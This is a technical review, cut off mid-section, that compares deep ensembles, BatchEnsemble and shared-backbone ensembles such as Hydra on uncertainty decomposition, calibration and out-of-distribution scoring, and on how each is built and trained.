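# Deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble and shared-backbone ensembles compared on uncertainty and cost

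## Predictive uncertainty and how it is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The last step is usually the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw scores (its logits) and scales the results to add up to one. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence in its answer. Anyone who acts on the answer needs to know how far to trust that number. A hospital, for instance, might accept high-confidence diagnoses and send the rest to a doctor.

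A network's confidence can be badly wrong, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. This happens partly because the exponential in the softmax turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability, and partly because the fixed list of classes has no entry for "none of these". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also found overconfidence on ordinary test images. The average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while an old five-layer design came close to matching the two. Newer architectures often do better on familiar data, according to Gillis and Trappenberg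 (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but that does not show how they behave on unfamiliar data.

One remedy is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several predictors, called members. Training pushes the members towards the same answers on the training data but constrains them much less elsewhere, so disagreement between them may indicate that an input is unfamiliar. A deep ensemble consists of K complete networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one set of weights, and each member rescales them with a small number of its own parameters. Shared-backbone ensembles, such as Hydra, run every input through one common stack of layers and then through K small output heads.

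### Shifted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes distribution shift from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Under distribution shift, the true label is still one of the classifier's classes, as when a cat is photographed in fog. An OOD input belongs to none of the classes, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Some papers call the two covariate shift and semantic shift, and some use "OOD" for both.

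Distribution shift and OOD inputs require different tests. Under distribution shift the network can still be right, so the natural test is whether its confidence falls as its accuracy falls. On an OOD input every available answer is wrong, so one can only test whether an uncertainty score separates the input from ordinary ones. Improving OOD detection can also reduce accuracy under shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outlier images. It got better at detecting most of the OOD test sets, but its accuracy on shifted images dropped by over 10%.

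### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

Write $p_k(y \mid x)$ for the probability that member $k$ gives to class $y$ on input $x$. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x).$$

The usual measure of how undecided a prediction is, for one member or for the average, is its entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when the probability is spread evenly. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

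$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The average entropy of the members' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data. Mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) equivalently describe mutual information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's, so it directly measures disagreement among the members. Some papers report the same quantity as Jensen–Shannon divergence.

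Three ensembles of two members each, on a problem with two classes, show the split at work. Entropies here use natural logarithms.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

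All three rows have the same averaged prediction. In the top row, each member gives a fairly high probability to a different class, so mutual information makes up more than half of the total uncertainty. In the bottom row, both members give the classes equal probability, so there is no disagreement. In the middle row, the members favor different classes, but the mutual information is close to zero because neither favors its class strongly. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the measure's known faults. It understates disagreement between members whose predictions are spread out but distinct.

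*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, although a measure of ignorance should be. The paper favors splitting each class's variance into the average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ over the members and the variance of $p_k$ across them. For either class in the top row of the table, these terms are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to the total variance of 0.25.

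*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, K, or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller, and that estimates from few members tend to be low. Comparisons between ensembles of different sizes are therefore suspect. The paper also shows that average member entropy and mutual information cannot vary freely when members are confident. Suppose three of four members put all their probability on one class, and the fourth puts 0.9 there and 0.1 on another class. All the uncertainty comes from one member disagreeing with the rest, yet the average member entropy is 0.081 and the mutual information only 0.036, so about 70% of the total counts as aleatoric. This coupling occurs only when the average member entropy is below log(2)/K, a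 limit proved for two classes and supported by simulations for more. The coupling matters in practice because larger networks make more confident predictions. In the paper's experiments, mutual information fell to about 20% of the total for the largest networks.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of mutual information and gives the usual reasons for still using it: it is widely used, conceptually clear and successful in practice. That seems fair as long as mutual information is read as a measure of disagreement between ensemble members, not of ignorance itself. K copies of one network, for example, have zero mutual information on every input, including random noise. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also partly a convention, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress, because the same variability can fall under either depending on the chosen model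 class and input features.

For regression, where the target is a number, variance takes the place of entropy. Each member outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, and with $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means,

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

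This is the law of total variance, which *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes as the regression analogue of the entropy split. If two members forecast temperatures of 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. The split requires each member to predict its own variance. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) compared this approach with the common shortcut of training members on squared error and using only the spread of their means. The shortcut gave worse uncertainty estimates on a toy problem.

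### Scoring the predicted probabilities

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the class the model rates most probable is correct. It does not depend on how high that probability is, so a correct prediction at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99. Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities can move in opposite directions. Late in one network's training, Guo and colleagues saw its test error fall from 29% to 27% while its probabilities came to fit the test data less well.

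The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true answer gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. NLL is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Its weakness is that a few confident errors can dominate the average, because the logarithm is steep near zero.

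The Brier score, also a proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It is bounded, so no single error can dominate it, but for the same reason it barely changes when the probability given to a rare event drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. Published values are not always directly comparable, because Ovadia and colleagues average the squared differences over the classes, whereas *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) sums them, which makes the score ten times as large on a problem with ten classes.

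NLL and the Brier score both mix accuracy with calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. The expected calibration error (ECE) isolates this property. One sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, often 15 of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

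$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE is easy to interpret, but a model can achieve a low ECE without making useful predictions. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. With ten equally common classes, such a model always assigns its answer a confidence of 0.1 and is right one time in ten. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and overconfidence can cancel underconfidence within a bin.

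In regression, calibration can be measured by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Blørstad and colleagues compare stated and actual coverage at levels from 2.5% to 97.5% and summarise the gaps in one number. Coverage does not measure how narrow the intervals are, so a model can have good coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. Because coverage is an average, it can also hide poor results on some inputs. For example, 95% coverage on four fifths of the inputs and 70% on the rest still averages 90%.

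### Scoring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

None of these measures applies to OOD inputs, which have no correct label. The standard test mixes familiar and OOD inputs, gives each a score such as the model's confidence, and measures how well the score separates the two groups. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold used in practice.

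The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when that threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. FPR95 ignores performance at every other threshold. It is also the stricter of the two measures in practice. Across 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 of over 60% for scores based on the network's outputs.

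ECE can improve with no gain in detection. The clearest case is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. For a single network with two classes, it also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so AUROC and FPR95 do not change however far ECE falls. With more classes the ranking can shift somewhat, but the procedure uses no unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues found that the calibration benefit did not carry over to shifted inputs either. After temperature scaling, ECE was low on ordinary test data but rose markedly as the images grew more corrupted.

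Many OOD tests don't measure disagreement between ensemble members. The usual score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists several published AUROCs for it. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for OOD detection and reports disagreement separately. For an ensemble, the score is the largest entry in the averaged prediction, which is 0.5 for all three ensembles in the table above. A good AUROC on this score is therefore not evidence that the members disagree on OOD inputs.

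Disagreement is also not always the better score. Xia and Bouganis trained five networks on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and averaged FPR95 over nine OOD sets. It was worst, at 79%, with mutual information as the score, compared with 62% for the entropy of a single network and 57% for the average member entropy. They attribute this to the OOD images making each member unsure on its own, which left little room for confident disagreement. Mutual information did best only on images selected because a network had been confidently wrong about them.

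Li and colleagues go further and argue that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because it concerns which label to assign, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A familiar image can be ambiguous because it contains several objects, and a network that has learned only what separates dogs from cats can confidently label an aeroplane a dog. They add that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate, even though OOD inputs can still occur. They demonstrated this with a linear layer on fixed features, where the data soon determine the few weights. The argument is weaker for large networks trained separately, which can agree on all the training data and still differ away from it, but it is a serious concern for ensemble members that share most of their weights.

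### The standard test sets

The same few image collections recur throughout this literature:

- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, small and in colour, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of images in 100 classes, and is harder.
- **Corrupted CIFAR-10** (CIFAR-10-C) applies blur, noise and other distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity, and is the usual test of distribution shift.
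- **SVHN** consists of photographed house numbers in the same format as CIFAR-10, and commonly supplies the OOD inputs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.
- **MNIST** has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and is easy enough to serve mainly for small controlled studies.

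## How the three kinds of ensemble are built and trained

Averaging K predictions helps only if the members differ, so every method needs some source of difference.

### Deep ensembles

The standard recipe for deep ensembles comes from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. K copies of one architecture start from different random weights, and each is trained on the whole training set, shuffled in a different order. The networks never exchange information, so they can train in parallel on separate machines. The suggested default is K = 5.

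The loss should be a proper scoring rule. For classification, the usual cross-entropy loss already qualifies, since it is the NLL. For regression, the recipe replaces squared error with the NLL of a Gaussian whose mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ are both outputs of the network:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

Raising the variance shrinks the second term but increases the first. If the squared error averages 4 on some inputs, the loss on those inputs is lowest when the predicted variance is also 4. To keep the variance positive, the network passes its variance output through a smooth, positive function and adds a small constant.

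An optional step is adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss. For each training pair $(x, y)$, the fast gradient sign method computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(\theta_k, x, y)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of member k, and $\epsilon$ is 1% of the range of each input feature. The network then minimizes the sum of the losses on $x$ and $x'$, both with label $y$. This pushes it to give similar predictions throughout a small neighborhood of each training point. In the original experiments the step improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size, and it beat steps in random directions. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the gain faded as K grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that it is not strictly necessary.

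The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the members' predicted distributions. In regression, this average is a mixture of K Gaussians, which the recipe replaces with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance to make intervals easy to compute.

Older ensemble methods often used bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect on an ensemble of four small networks on CIFAR-10. The ensemble reached 80.7% accuracy with different random initial weights and all the data, against 78.4% with bagging and shared initial weights. Training on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the set, caused a similar drop, so most of the loss came from missing data rather than duplicates. *On Joint Regularization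 and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) summarizes earlier work showing that members differ mainly because of their random initial weights and less because of the order of the data.

#### Why each member has its own loss

Since the average is what the ensemble outputs, one might expect it to be better to train the networks together on the loss of that average. Lee and colleagues tried this and found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.3% when they averaged the logits during training, and to 77.1% when they averaged the probabilities, which is no better than a single network. One reason is visible in the gradient. If the loss depends on the members' outputs $z_k$ only through their mean $\bar z$, then

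$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar z},$$

which is the same for every member. A member that got the example right receives the same correction as one that got it wrong. The members' weights still differ, so they do not become identical at once, but nothing in the signal responds to their individual mistakes. Lee and colleagues attribute the further loss from averaging probabilities to numerical instability.

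Rewarding difference directly can also harm accuracy. In another of their experiments, each example updated only the member with the lowest loss on it. Each of the four networks came to specialize in some of the classes, and for 93% of test images at least one network was right. But the averaged prediction was right only 28% of the time, because most members had not learned to recognize most classes.

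Even with separate training, the best settings for one network may not be the best for the ensemble. The NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' NLLs, and the gap grows as the members disagree more about the probability of the true class. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses average 0.655, but the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511. A setting that makes each network slightly worse can therefore improve the ensemble if it makes the networks differ more.

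Despite this, people commonly tune a single network and reuse its settings for all K members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this practice with joint tuning, which chooses settings by the ensemble's own loss, on image, graph, table and text classification. Joint tuning generally matched or improved the results, though the gains varied a lot. The benefit was clearest for early stopping (halting training when validation results stop improving) and for temperature scaling. Tuning these two jointly takes little compute, whereas a joint search over weight decay, a penalty on large weights, requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value. Joint tuning also needs validation data that no member has trained on. As a compromise, they propose giving the members validation sets that only partly overlap, which leaves more data for training.

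### BatchEnsemble: one weight matrix, many scalings

Consider a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs. It multiplies its input $x$ by an $m \times n$ weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. A deep ensemble stores K such matrices. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, store one matrix $W$ and build the others from it:

$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^\top).$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, $r_k$ is a vector of $m$ numbers, and $s_k$ is a vector of $n$ numbers. Their outer product $r_k s_k^\top$ is a rank-one matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $r_{k,i}\,s_{k,j}$. The members share $W$, and each has its own $r_k$ and $s_k$. Training adjusts $W$ and all the vectors together. Papers often call $W$ the slow weights and $r_k s_k^\top$ the fast weights.

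The program never has to build $W_k$. Output $j$ of member $k$, before the nonlinear function, is

$$\bigl(W_k^\top x\bigr)_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{ij}\, r_{k,i}\, s_{k,j}\, x_i = s_{k,j} \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{ij}\,(r_{k,i}\, x_i).$$

The factor $s_{k,j}$ does not depend on $i$, so it moves outside the sum, and $r_{k,i}$ can attach to the input. For the whole layer this gives

$$\phi\bigl(W_k^\top x\bigr) = \phi\Bigl(\bigl(W^\top (x \circ r_k)\bigr) \circ s_k\Bigr).$$

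In words, member $k$ scales the inputs by $r_k$, applies the common matrix, and scales the outputs by $s_k$. A small example confirms it. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r_k = (1, -1), \quad s_k = (2, 1), \quad x = (1, 1).$$

Scaling the input gives $(1, -1)$, multiplying by $W^\top$ gives $(-2, -2)$, and scaling the output gives $(-4, -2)$. Building the member's own matrix first,

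$$W_k = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -6 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

leads to the same $(-4, -2)$. The example also shows the restriction that the method accepts. A member can strengthen, weaken or reverse any input or output of the layer, but it cannot adjust a single connection on its own.

The scaling form lets one matrix multiplication serve all members. Stack a batch of $B$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. Let row $b$ of $R$ hold the vector $r_k$ of whichever member handles input $b$, and fill $S$ with the vectors $s_k$ in the same way. The layer then computes

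$$Y = \phi\bigl(((X \circ R)\,W) \circ S\bigr).$$

Papers differ in which vector scales the inputs and which scales the outputs, but the method is the same. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) and Zamyatin and colleagues write the weight matrix with outputs as rows, so in their notation $s_k$ scales the inputs and $r_k$ scales the outputs.

#### Splitting or repeating the batch

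The formula does not specify which member handles which input. At test time every member must predict on every input, so the program repeats the batch K times and averages the K predictions for each input. During training, there are two ways to assign inputs to members.

Wen and colleagues split each batch equally among the members. With 128 images and K = 4, each member gets 32, and a training step takes little more computation than for a single network. The shared matrix $W$ is still trained on all 128 images, but each pair $r_k$, $s_k$ is trained on only 32. To compensate, Wen and colleagues trained for 375 passes over the data instead of 250, and they report that a batch four times as large works equally well without the extra passes. Even with 375 passes, each member is trained on only as many images as in about 94 full passes. Each member also needed about 32 images per batch for batch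 normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using averages over the batch, so the batch cannot be too small. *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022) describes a variant that assigns each example to a member at random instead of splitting the batch equally.

The alternative is to repeat the batch in training as well, so that every member learns from the whole batch at each step. Zamyatin and colleagues trained this way, and *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes it as the normal procedure. Each step then processes K times as many rows, which brings training time close to that of a deep ensemble.

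The choice also affects how members come to differ. Wen and colleagues suggest that splitting encourages diversity because members learn from different examples at each step. The effect is weaker than in bagging, because if the data are reshuffled before every pass, each member eventually trains on nearly all of them, only in a different order. With a repeated batch, all members get the same examples at each step and differ only because of their starting values. Results from one scheme may therefore not hold for the other.

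Repeating the batch also allows training on either the average of the members' losses or the loss of their averaged prediction. Splitting the batch doesn't allow this choice, because each example has a prediction from only one member. Zamyatin and colleagues computed each member's loss separately. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) treated the choice as a setting to tune.

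#### Starting values of r and s

The starting values of $r_k$ and $s_k$ need to differ between members without destroying the signal that passes through the layer. If every entry started at 1, all members would begin as the same network, and with a repeated batch and separate losses they would receive identical updates and stay identical. Values near 0 also fail, because multiplying the shared weights by them gives weights close to 0.

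*Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) gives an example of this second failure. It added BatchEnsemble vectors to Mistral 7B, a pretrained language model, and first drew their values from two standard schemes centered on 0. The model's answers became nonsense. Moving the center to 1 while keeping the same spread made the answers coherent again. The scheme with the larger spread gave more varied answers, and the paper adopted it on the view that more diversity improves uncertainty estimates.

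Networks trained from scratch commonly start with each entry either set to +1 or −1 at random or drawn from a Gaussian centered on 1. Wen and colleagues found the random signs sufficient for diversity. For the Gaussian, Zamyatin and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.5, which they attribute to the original implementation. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) used 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

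Each shared weight is multiplied by two random numbers, so these options differ more than they may appear to. The table gives the standard deviation of the product $r_{k,i}\,s_{k,j}$ and the share of weights whose sign changes when multiplied by this product at the start of training.

| Starting values of r and s | Standard deviation of the product | Share of weights with reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
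| Gaussian around 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.14 | practically none |
| Gaussian around 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.75 | about 4% |
| Gaussian around 1, standard deviation 0.75 | 1.20 | about 17% |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 1 | 50% |

Random signs leave the size of every weight unchanged but reverse half of them, so members begin as very different functions. With a narrow Gaussian, they begin as slight variations on one network. This fits an earlier observation, repeated in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, that random signs often give more diverse members. Some of the initial difference may not survive training.

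There is no agreed best choice of starting values for $r_k$ and $s_k$. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* found that performance was sensitive to them and searched over two Gaussian spreads and two sign probabilities for each dataset and architecture. It also tried halving the learning rate for $r_k$ and $s_k$. A poor BatchEnsemble result can partly reflect these settings, so a fair comparison should report how they were chosen.

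#### Convolutions, normalization and weight decay

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Such a layer has a grid of weights, often 3 × 3, for every pair of input and output channels. The original BatchEnsemble implementation gives each member one factor per input channel and one per output channel, and applies them at every position in the image. Each member therefore multiplies all the weights in a grid by the same number, which can change their overall strength and sign but not their pattern.

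Zamyatin and colleagues also tested a version that changes the shape of each 3 × 3 grid by multiplying it by its own rank-one matrix, which takes six numbers per grid. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels then needs 24,576 numbers per member, compared with 128 for channel scaling and 36,864 for the shared filters themselves, so most of the parameter savings that motivate BatchEnsemble are lost. This version slightly improved calibration and OOD detection but lowered accuracy.

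With batch normalization, members can share one normalization layer or have one each. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* names this choice and the spread of the starting values as the two most sensitive settings. It used separate layers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which made the larger spread of 0.75 workable. The two settings interact because a normalization layer divides out the size of $s_k$, leaving only the signs, if it directly follows the scaled outputs and computes its averages for one member alone. The member can still differ through the scale and shift that its own normalization layer learns.

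Weight decay also needs a small adjustment, because it normally penalizes the members' matrices $W_k$, which the program never builds. Wen and colleagues penalized either the average of these matrices, which takes little computation, or $W$ alone, and found that both worked equally well. In the smaller experiments of *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, BatchEnsemble could overfit without regularization.

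### Hydra: one head for each teacher

Hydra (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) is a shared-backbone method that trains its K heads to copy an existing deep ensemble. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The similarly named "Hydra Ensembles" of Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, have no teacher ensemble. They remove different attention heads, which are internal parts of a transformer, from copies of one pretrained model and merge what remains. From here on, "Hydra" always means the 2020 method.

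Ordinary ensemble distillation trains a student with one output to match the ensemble's average. With $p_k$ for the prediction of teacher $k$, $\bar p$ for the teachers' average and $q$ for the student's prediction, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)\bigr],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\mathbb{E}_x$ an average over the training inputs. Hydra gives head $k$ its own prediction $q_k$ and its own teacher:

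$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hydra}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q_k)\Bigr].$$

The loss now averages the divergences over members, which preserves any differences between the members' predictions. The three two-member ensembles tabulated in the previous section all average to (0.5, 0.5), so distilling the mean would give the student the same target for all three, although their mutual information ranges from 0 to 0.368. Hydra would instead train its heads on the original pairs of predictions.

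The two losses are closely related. If all of Hydra's heads gave the same prediction $q$, its loss on one input would be

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) = \operatorname{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q) + I,$$

where $I$ is the teachers' mutual information on that input. Identical heads can bring the first term to zero by matching the mean, but they can never get below $I$. The reward for separating the heads is therefore exactly the teachers' disagreement on the inputs used for distillation. If the teachers nearly agree on those inputs, the reward is small, however much they disagree elsewhere.

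For classification, Tran and colleagues divide the logits of both teachers and heads by a temperature $T$ above 1 during training. Teachers often put almost all their probability on one class, and the temperature flattens these distributions, which makes them easier to match. Dividing by $T$ also shrinks the gradients by a factor of $T^2$, so they multiply the loss by $T^2$ to keep its weight relative to any other penalty. They set $T$ back to 1 for prediction.

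In regression, each teacher and each head outputs a mean and a variance. Write $\mu_k, \sigma_k^2$ for the teacher and $\hat\mu_k, \hat\sigma_k^2$ for its head. The divergence between the two Gaussians has an exact formula:

$$\operatorname{KL} = \log\frac{\hat\sigma_k}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^2}{2\hat\sigma_k^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Hydra can thus reproduce a mixture of K Gaussians, while a student distilled from the mean has to fit that mixture with a single Gaussian. If two teachers predict narrow Gaussians centered on 10 and 14 degrees, that student would predict one broad Gaussian centered on 12.

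#### The two training phases

Tran and colleagues first train the backbone with a single head to match the teachers' average, as in ordinary distillation, until the network converges. They then add K − 1 copies of the head, assign each of the K heads to a teacher, and continue training with Hydra's loss.

All heads give the same prediction when they are first copied, but they can still diverge because each is compared with a different teacher and so gets a different gradient. The first phase learns what the heads have in common, so the second only has to fit the deviations from the mean. Tran and colleagues report that Hydra sometimes failed to converge without this two-phase procedure, and that it was usually faster than other initialization schemes when those worked.

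The designer also has to decide where the backbone ends. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used everything before the last residual block of a ResNet-20 as the backbone and gave each head its own copy of that block. For MNIST, they kept the whole original network as the backbone and added heads with two hidden layers of 100 units. Larger heads have more capacity to imitate the teachers but require more computation, which matters at the ensemble size of 50 that they used. Hydra still requires training all K teachers first, so it saves computation only at prediction time.

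### Heads trained directly from labels

The simplest shared-backbone ensemble needs no teachers. A last-layer ensemble puts K linear heads on one backbone and trains each head on the true labels, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(y \mid x)\Bigr].$$

The heads of a shared-backbone ensemble all have the same target, so heads that start with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical. Each head therefore needs a different random initialization.

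In joint training, the backbone and the heads are trained together from the start. The sum of the heads' gradients updates the backbone, so its features have to suit all heads at once. With a frozen backbone, one first trains an ordinary network, then fixes its weights and fits new heads to its features. This takes little compute and works with an existing model, but the ensemble doesn't capture any uncertainty about the features themselves.

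Linear heads on the same fixed features converge to the same weights, even from different starting weights, if they are trained long enough using cross-entropy with weight decay, because this loss is convex in a head's weights and has a single minimum. Joint training has the same problem, since the heads share one set of features when it ends. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that bagging is a good source of diversity for models that can be fitted by convex optimization, so it may be sensible here even though it hurts full networks. Gillis and Trappenberg describe other variants that give each head a different loss function, add a term that pushes the heads' predictions apart, or combine several heads with dropout, which switches off random units during prediction.

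### The scale of branching depth

All the methods with separate layers can be ordered by the depth at which the network divides. Lee and colleagues call such networks TreeNets. The first layers form a shared trunk, and after a chosen point each member continues on its own branch. Dividing at the input gives K separate networks, and never dividing gives a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg describe last-layer ensembles as the extreme case of a TreeNet.

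| Ensemble | Layers shared by all members | Layers of each member | Source of the training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | None | The whole network | Labels |
| TreeNet | The first few or more | All later layers | Labels |
| Hydra, as built for CIFAR-10 | All before the last residual block | The last block and the output layer | A separate teacher for each head |
| Last-layer ensemble | All but the last | One linear layer | Labels |

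Lee and colleagues tested several points at which to divide a shared network into branches, using ImageNet. With five members based on AlexNet, an early image network, fully separate networks reached 59.5% accuracy. Sharing the first convolutional layer gave 59.6%, sharing three gave 58.4%, and sharing all five gave 55.3%, below the 56.8% of a single network. With four members based on another design, Network in Network, every division point they tried gave about 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for separate networks. Individual branches were two to three points more accurate than separately trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layers benefit from receiving training signal from several branches at once.

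Sharing a few early layers therefore need not reduce accuracy. However, these experiments did not measure calibration or OOD detection, and more accurate branches are not necessarily more diverse. The experiments also used network designs from before 2015, so the best place to split the network may well be different in current designs.

BatchEnsemble members share most of the weights in every layer and differ slightly in each. Because they never branch, BatchEnsemble doesn't fit on this scale.

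## What theory says about how far members can differ

A deep ensemble's design doesn't limit how far its members can differ, so theory about deep ensembles concerns which solutions the members reach in training and whether their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. BatchEnsemble and shared-backbone ensembles do limit how their members can differ, so one can prove which differences their designs rule out.

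### Deep ensembles as samples from a posterior

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about the right model as a probability distribution over network weights $\theta$. One chooses a prior $p(\theta)$ before seeing the training data $D$, updates it to a posterior $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)$, and averages predictions over the posterior:

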